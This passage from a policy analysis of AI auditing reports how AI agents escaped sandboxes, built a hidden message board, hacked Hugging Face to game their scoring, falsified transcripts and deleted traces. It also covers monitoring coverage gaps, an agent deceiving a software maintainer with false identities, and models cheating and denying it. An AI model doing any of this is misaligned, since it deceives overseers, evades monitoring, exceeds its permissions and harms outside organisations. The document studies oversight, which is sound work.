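| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff and decisions, internal safety communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
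| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and say their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, but they acknowledge that in the cheapest kind of audit, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. Apollo's four months at OpenAI come close to AAL-2 in length and in access to training records, but its four claims cover much less of the company than an AAL-2 audit would.

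### How much each kind of access is worth

Each increase in access exposes more of a developer's secrets, so it matters how much it improves the review. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by simulating audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers, then scored it on new ones. They repeated this with different combinations of how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

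Their first task was a fairness audit, for which the researchers trained 1,650 small models. The probe estimated the gap, from 0 to 1, between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Seeing inside helped less because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor who can collect enough outputs hardly needs anything else.

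The results were very different when the developer cheated by sometimes answering the auditor's query with the model's response to another input, chosen to reverse the verdict while keeping the model's confidence about the same. The researchers scored the probe by how often it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the verdicts scored about 0.50 however many queries it made. On average, adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is still weak, though the best combinations did better. These models were tiny, with five input features each, but an evaluator of a large model who receives only answers through the developer's interface also has to trust that they came from the right model.

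The third task, detecting lies, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a factual statement. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. With access to the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by opening a single layer, at least for lies of this kind.

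With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kinds of lies they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as when a model falsely denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind of lie they did no better than guessing, and more access or more training data sometimes lowered their scores. A plausible explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is missing when a model lies for other reasons. Safety researchers worry most about lies that nobody asked for, and no auditor has a large set of labelled examples of these. White-box access is useful for investigating such lies, but a probe's high score on the lies it was trained on does not show that it will detect them.

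Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade deeper access for more queries or computing power. But Charnock and colleagues think one aspect of access generally cannot replace another, because some flaws are very hard to find from outside, whatever documents the evaluator has. The experiments support such trades when the outputs already contain the answer, as in the fairness audit, but much less when the auditor suspects the developer or the model of deception. Many of the published charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so real auditors should expect somewhat lower scores.

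The experiments leave out logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR used evidence of this kind in two confidential reviews in 2026.

### What two confidential reviews found

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents could escape human control inside the companies that build them. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, names the participants as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities, their alignment and the measures that control them.

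METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers 44 incidents in which agents misbehaved. METR drew them from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and its own tests, in which some models had cheated. It rated the incidents on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user allowed, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment, and on what the agent had done to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence.

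Confidentiality probably helped METR obtain the private reports. But nobody can turn the 44 incidents into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Readers also cannot safely compare the companies, because the one that reported most frankly may look the worst.

METR concluded that models had "the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start small rogue deployments at all four companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In a rogue deployment, agents act without authorisation and pursue goals of their own, such as acquiring more computing power. David Rein of METR, who tested the defences from inside Anthropic, found excessive permissions and weaknesses in monitoring that a model could exploit. He also found that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage yet.

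An outsider using the public product could have found some of the models' incompetence but none of the weaknesses in Anthropic's permissions. The incompetence is reassuring, but that finding will become outdated sooner, because models improve within months while excessive permissions remain until somebody removes them. METR planned a second round of tests for later in the year.

METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system was much narrower. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the review aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or evade the monitoring. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff.

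In three weeks the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Broadly, agents could have hidden many of their actions from the monitoring system, and coding agents could have escaped their restrictions. The researchers also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, so the system could not cover the rest however well it worked. No customer could have made that estimate. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, which in effect confirms that they were real.

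That is a lot for two people to find, and it is good evidence that inside access improves reviews. But METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes, according to CNA. A fix may block the exploit a tester demonstrated but leave a close variant open. The people who found the original flaw are well placed to look for such variants, and a short second visit would have let them do so. The findings also apply to the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI expanded it during the review, so the coverage estimate may have been out of date by the time the summary appeared in October.

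Because the reviewers could not disclose redactions, readers cannot tell whether the published list of flaws is complete. METR and Redwood said they did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

### What secrecy costs in quality

Nobody outside OpenAI, METR and Redwood can repeat the monitoring review. A second team might narrow the estimate of 75 to 94 per cent or find that the method missed a source of traffic, but it would need the same logs and a description of how the researchers counted. A test of a model is easier to repeat than a review of a company, but it still requires continued access to the version tested. Developers replace their models every few months, so evaluators may be unable to check a surprising result unless the developer keeps the old version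 available.

Secrecy also excludes most of the people who might notice a mistake. In July 2025, AISI criticised published research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI found that many of the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that people often exaggerated the results. In one well-known Anthropic test, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options. Critics could object to this because the set-up was public. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the criticism to dismiss such tests as designed to produce headlines, but it did identify real weaknesses in the methods.

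In a confidential review, the developer is usually the only reader who can challenge the details. It has a strong incentive to point out false alarms, but much less to point out dangers the reviewer missed. Its corrections can therefore make individual statements more accurate but the report as a whole too favourable. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the full report and look for what the first missed.

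Other developers lose the chance to learn as well. Any company that runs large numbers of agents needs a way to monitor them, and some of its engineers have probably made the same mistakes as OpenAI's. They can learn from the public summary that monitoring systems can fail, but not exactly where to look. Brundage and colleagues hope that auditors who work with several companies will spread good practice between them. METR had the opportunity to do this when it worked with four developers, but it needs each developer's consent to share what it learned.

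Developers have occasionally shared results directly. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's models. They tested only publicly released models, so neither had to show a rival an unreleased system. A similar exchange about monitoring systems would be harder because it would reveal current defences, but the companies could share a full report privately once they had fixed the flaws.

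### Whether openness catches errors

Publication would not necessarily have corrected these reviews. Comparing two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models, gives a rough test of whether openness catches errors. Most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is unpublished, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, is public.

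Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, had mathematicians write and check the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, it put the share of problems with errors at 42 per cent in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A tally by systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. Most of the problems had been in use since February 2025, so the errors remained for well over a year while the problems were kept secret, despite expert vetting.

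The public benchmark also had many errors. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited little more than a quarter of the tasks, so the true share may be higher, or the remaining tasks may be mostly sound. The percentages for the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. In both, many errors remained for more than a year, although anyone could have read the programming tasks during that time.

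Outsiders can check a developer's score on a public benchmark by running the test themselves, which they could not do with FrontierMath's unpublished problems. Around the start of 2025, the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a score of about 30 per cent, where OpenAI had reported 48.9, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. The scores differed because OpenAI used software that guided the model closely, while Cuadron's left it more freedom. Neither score was simply wrong, but his result showed how much the official figure depended on OpenAI's choice of software.

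Publishing the programming tasks also made scores on them less reliable. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, so a high score might partly reflect memorization. FrontierMath's secrecy was meant to prevent this.

Two benchmarks are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that having someone assigned to look for errors matters more than how many people are allowed to look. In both cases, most of the known errors were found when an organisation with a stake in the benchmark paid for a systematic audit. Openness allowed independent checks but did not ensure that anyone would check every problem.

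Evaluators who test for biological or hacking skills also keep their questions private, for good reasons, and few of them have Epoch's resources. If expert mathematicians let errors into 42 per cent of their problems, some private safety tests are probably faulty too. A faulty marking scheme can reject a dangerous model's correct answers and make the model look incapable. Evaluators could reduce this risk by letting a rival evaluator audit their questions in confidence.

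### Deep access without handing over the model

Some of the secrecy around models may be avoidable, because a developer can let evaluators study a model closely without giving them a copy. The simplest method is an interface through which evaluators ask to inspect activations or fine-tune the model. The computation runs on the developer's servers, and evaluators receive only the result. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements structured access and think they make Access Level 2 achievable now.

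Not holding a copy of the weights also protects evaluators, because no one can steal the weights from them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

An evaluator who tests a model through an interface must still trust the developer's servers. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, reduces the need for that trust. The developer loads an encrypted model into it, and the evaluator loads encrypted test questions. Both inspect the program that will run the test, and the hardware issues a signed record of the program it loaded. The enclave releases only the results they agreed on in advance, which keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator. A zero-knowledge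 proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model achieved a published score.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that little information might have to leave such a system. They averaged a layer's activations over the model's reply and compressed them to 256 numbers before passing them to their probe. An enclave could do the same and release only those numbers, or only the probe's output, which would reveal less about the model's design than the raw activations would.

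These tools are not ready for routine use on the largest models. The enclaves that Charnock and colleagues describe still require all parties to be online at once, and the cryptographic methods must become much more efficient before they can handle computations of this size. Even the permitted results can leak secrets, because a skilled evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A developer may therefore want to limit the number or precision of the results, but this can also weaken the test.

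An enclave also doesn't let an evaluator confirm that the developer loaded the right model. A signed record can prove that the same weights ran in the test and in the public product, but only if the developer installs similar checks on the servers its customers use. The record cannot rule out a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues propose looking for such models by accounting for all of a company's computing hardware, a method that belongs to their highest assurance levels and is not yet practical.

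Better technology would also have done little for the monitoring review. METR and Redwood found the flaws by reading OpenAI's code and talking to its engineers, without needing a copy of the model. The risk to OpenAI was that two outsiders would learn how its defences worked and remember it afterwards. Encryption cannot prevent that, so developers will continue to depend on contracts and conflict-of-interest rules for the most detailed reviews of how they operate.

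## Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Different kinds of review are usually hard to compare because each looks at a different model or company. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an exception. OpenAI investigated its own agents and invited outside evaluators to study them, and in September an uninvited group worked out part of what happened from traces on the public internet.

### What happened

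In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. They got online through an internal store of software packages, used the same store to exchange messages, and found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the web. OpenAI later reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

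Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

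OpenAI released the details in stages. On 5 August, two of its staff described the message board in a security conference talk, which SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) covered. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) pointed out that the company had not put this new information in a blog post or written report. OpenAI published its 38-page technical report on 26 August.

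METR's invited inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day and runs to 91 pages. Its authors are Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as METR's contractor. The uninvited account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, followed on 25 September. Its eight authors include three from Parse, a startup that converts websites into data for software developers, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit.

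| | OpenAI | METR | Swarm traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions | The researchers |
| Events covered | Early May to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | Mainly the days of the attack |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and staff, and what Hugging Face told it | 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Nearly a million public web links, decoded into over 80,000 pieces of code |
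| Time allowed | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI, within four weeks of drafting and revision | Two weeks, by the researchers' own choice |
| Who could change the text | OpenAI | METR wrote it; OpenAI could redact anything non-public and suggest edits | The researchers, who also made redactions that Hugging Face requested |
| Main addition | The warnings before the attack and the damage to OpenAI's own systems | The agents' reasoning, their teamwork and their tampering with records | Public data that anyone can check, and details of what agents attempted |

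### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Only OpenAI had the records needed to describe the two months before the attack. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files it could not open, and it tried to break out through the package store to fetch them. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and agents accessing the internet against the rules.

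OpenAI had two further chances to stop them. On 27 June, responders followed up a security alert and found ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

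These admissions were embarrassing, which makes them credible, but they are incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response, yet its own responders had identified the board on 27 June. The information evidently stopped somewhere between the responders and those leaders. An investigator would want to know where, and whether anyone had a reason not to pass it on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and wrote that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

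No outsider has published a check of this part of the story. OpenAI said the security company CrowdStrike, an adviser, helped validate its understanding of the incident. But CrowdStrike was one of the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and American law can treat such work as privileged, which would let OpenAI withhold the working papers. METR's agreement did not allow it to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. On the day both reports appeared, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

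### Six days and a late delivery of transcripts

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, but METR could not check whether that was the first time. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The agreement did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July or anything that happened in May.

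The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected and roughly 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and got another 200 or so transcripts, plus the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could say plainly what might be missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without the full data because reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and invited the investigators back for two days to settle their questions. During that second visit, the investigators began tracing messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. A random sample contained 15 messages about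 the Hugging Face attack, and they could identify the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, which it had declined to do nine days earlier. It found them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and brought the investigators back on 15 and 16 August. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and thought they had found the responsible agent for six of the other seven. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

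The new transcripts made the findings more precise and also changed them. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. Every case they saw was a small, obvious test, but an earlier search for deception had missed the technique. If OpenAI had held to its choice of 3 August, METR would probably have published a careful report that lacked one of its most worrying findings.

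OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, and METR for measuring how much evidence it lacked. Readers would have learned very little from a statement that OpenAI had selected the transcripts. But a company would not want its report printed beside a statement that the investigators had seen 30 per cent of the evidence. That concern may have helped bring about the third visit, though neither side gives it as the reason.

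METR could not rule out that agents had altered OpenAI's data, though it thought this unlikely. The data came from a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July, a day after agents had gained the ability to change it. The investigators also could not question the internal research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was prudent after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from running the model again in slightly different conditions, which is the obvious way to find out what drove it. A sealed test environment might have let them do so while keeping the model contained.

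### What the agents were after

METR used the transcripts to describe the attack from the agents' side. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in total. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* said the report added details of how the agents had communicated that OpenAI had not presented in its talk.

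METR's most useful finding is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how they would be scored. In July OpenAI had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators found that the agents hardly needed solutions. Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, recounts that within four hours they had a universal cheat and could work out the flag for any exercise. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in a forbidden way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the original cheat would have worked.

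This matters for the remedy because a company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will guard the answers better, which would have achieved little here. METR's account points to impossible tasks and to agents that keep trying when they should report that a task can't be done. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did.

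OpenAI had asked METR to add the question of whether the nature of the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to the behaviour. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into as instructed, and METR found that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own report describes agents doing similar things in May while working on spreadsheets and protein data. In both settings, agents faced tasks they could not complete with the tools they had. METR could not make this comparison because the events of May were out of scope, so its answer alone could suggest that the problem was limited to one faulty hacking test.

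According to OpenAI's report, the research agents that set up the July message board had been in training during the weeks when the earlier board existed. Training may have rewarded them for using the earlier board, which might explain where the behaviour came from. METR could not test this because its agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### AI models as investigators

Three people could not read this evidence in six days. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed other agents. OpenAI provided the computing for free, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR took no fee. The free computing was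 useful only for the investigation, so it seems unlikely to have added to whatever goodwill OpenAI had already gained from the invitation.

The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a bigger problem, because METR used it to sort the evidence and it was one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no specific lie, but wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately given a misleading picture in its analysis, and that reading about other agents' collusion might have encouraged this.

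METR did catch ordinary mistakes by the analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the report may describe those agents too charitably or make them look better organised than they were.

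The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could read. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. For three of them, including the final search for agents that had evaded automated security and monitoring, it did not have time to read and use much of the results. With another week, the investigators could have read that material and checked more of the summaries against the original transcripts. Another developer's model could have repeated the searches, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its transcripts, which is hard to imagine without the kind of sealed computing described in the previous section.

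### Redactions, edits and a footnote

The terms let METR give a general description of the scope and conditions of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides looked for wording to mark each redaction. METR also stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This was better than the arrangement for that summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which did not let the reviewers disclose redactions at all.

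METR's private version for OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. Readers can't use a paraphrase to check whether METR understood the agent correctly, and METR was sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

OpenAI also removed some of what METR had written about how the internal research model was trained and used. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI said it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. This may or may not overlap with the passage it cut from METR's report. The investigators could not compare the two before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report, although OpenAI had read several of their drafts and used their work in preparing its own account.

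In response to OpenAI's comments, METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, as well as correcting errors. Many of these changes were probably improvements, but if a sentence was softened, readers can't see that in the report as they could with a redaction.

METR disclosed in a footnote that its investigators knew a damaging report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stood by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. The report's answers to the seven questions therefore deserve more confidence than its tone, its emphasis or its praise for OpenAI, which METR thanked for setting an "excellent precedent".

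The terms did not prevent the investigators from speaking for themselves. Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized only OpenAI, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. He wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. His complaint is a little harsh, since OpenAI could have admitted nobody, but "independent" does need qualifying because METR reached its own conclusions without controlling the questions or dates.

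### A reconstruction from public traces

*Swarm traces* required nobody's permission. On 11 September the engineers at Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for evidence of this, they found a chain of shortened web links that contained fragments of a computer program. The agents had stored code this way during the attack because they could load web pages but could not send data directly. The team scanned millions of links and in two weeks reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code from nearly a million links.

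Other outsiders had looked before them. At the end of July, the security company HiddenLayer analysed files that an agent had left in two public repositories on Hugging Face. Simon Willison described on his blog how another team searched for AI agents on old forums and wikis, and asked the AI model Kimi K3 where to look.

Swarm traces somewhat overstates its novelty in saying that none of its details had ever been public. OpenAI's August report had already described agents using a public screenshot service to run code and retrieve the results, and had acknowledged that they accessed Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. But the reconstruction adds a good deal about what the agents wanted there. They searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their own evaluation, which fits METR's conclusion about the motive and comes from evidence that OpenAI did not select. Agents also tried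 to delete traces of their work, sent messages to other companies' AI models, and attempted to build a program to pass captchas, the tests that websites use to keep out bots.

These are mostly attempts, and DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* noted that it is not clear whether they succeeded. The agents tried to get past the captchas to open Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI told METR that it had not observed them open any. Recovered code also reveals little about an agent's reasons. For example, a command to delete a file doesn't show whether the agent meant to deceive a human, fool the imagined scorer or tidy up. METR had the agents' reasoning, so it could say that they were trying to fool the scorer in the cases of transcript tampering it saw.

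The reconstruction's main strength is that other people can check it, because the researchers published their dataset after removing credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They told Hugging Face on 21 September, and it confirmed that the code matched what its own investigators had found and that it had revoked the exposed credentials in July. At its request, they also removed user names and some notes on its systems. They told OpenAI only on 24 September, the day before publication. OpenAI said that it had not had a chance to review the report, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating.

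The late notice protected the authors from pressure over their text, but it also meant they published without any corrections OpenAI might have offered. A week's notice would have been fairer, and OpenAI could not have used it to redact anything because it had no contract with the authors.

Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, although it said the code in them duplicated material it already had. The links had been open to anyone for more than two months. By then, two companies had worked on the incident, as had CrowdStrike and METR, but the links were found only when a startup followed a hunch.

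This kind of work depends on luck. In this case, the agents happened to use public services that kept what they stored there. An attack that stayed inside a company's own network might leave nothing for outsiders to find. But public traces can reveal incidents that an invited investigator is not allowed to pursue. METR could not examine whether the same agents had hacked targets unconnected to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents targeted several more websites, including a German online forum and the site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It expected to need months to review all the cases and notify those affected.

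### METR's proposal for incident investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a regular procedure for such events. AI companies would systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Each investigation would cover the motives behind the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations, or at least review the company's own.

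METR did not get this at OpenAI. Six of its seven questions there resembled ones in the proposal, and they mostly concerned what the agents did and thought. OpenAI's terms left out three others: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. These three matter most for preventing the next incident. The May events in OpenAI's report suggest that the attack did belong to a broader pattern. The report also discusses causes, such as rewarding models for persistence, but METR had no opportunity to test that explanation.

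The proposal has a weakness: the company keeps the log, so it has a large say in which incidents count as serious. On 27 June OpenAI's staff judged that an evaluation could continue even though its agents were using an unauthorised message board. Anyone logging the event on that basis would probably have rated it minor. A rule could take that decision away from the company, for example by requiring an outside inquiry whenever an agent gains administrator rights it was not given or reaches another organisation's systems. Either condition would have started an inquiry before the attack on Hugging Face.

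According to METR, Anthropic had also reported incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The agreement with OpenAI does not apply to METR's inquiry into those incidents, and it is unclear from the Hugging Face reports whether METR has published that inquiry or on what terms. The inquiry would be more than a repetition if METR had access to the training records and Anthropic could comment on the text but not edit it.

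## Government testing and the secrecy of its results

METR could examine only the dates, questions and records that OpenAI agreed to open. Governments can pass laws requiring access, but the British and American governments still test frontier models only with the developers' consent, and outsiders learn little about how the American review works. The European Commission can compel a developer to give it access to a model, but must then protect the company's secrets.

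| Body | What it may demand | What it tests | What it publishes | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Nothing; developers volunteer access | Help with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons, autonomy, effects on society, safeguards | What it chooses, including bad news about named models | Only its own tests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; developers volunteer access | National security risks, partly in classified settings | Guidance; feedback on models goes to developers | Nothing |
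| White House framework | Nothing; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Advanced hacking skill | Neither its benchmark nor its rules | Nothing, though other laws still apply |
| European Commission | The model, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risks | No set duty to publish an evaluation | It can fine a developer and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market |

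### What AISI tests and what it publishes

AISI is a directorate of a British government department, with no power to demand access to a model or block its release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, describes testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend one or two weeks probing the model by hand, and the most serious cases get several weeks of work by outside experts. AISI also wrote that the science was too immature to certify any model as safe. Its findings are therefore advisory, and a company may release a model that did badly.

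According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. Almost all of that exchange was private, which probably helped, since the testers were looking for ways around safeguards that Anthropic had not finished building.

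AISI decides which of its results the public sees. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reports like this show that AISI will publish bad news, but they don't show how much it withholds. A list of the models it has tested, with dates but no results, would let readers see which tests it has not reported on.

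### The August 2026 report

AISI's most damaging publication, its *Incident Report*, describes an accident in its own testing. The report covers 122 test runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking problem. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total directed at real people and organisations.

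The worst series of actions came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, researched its volunteer maintainers, and created several false identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

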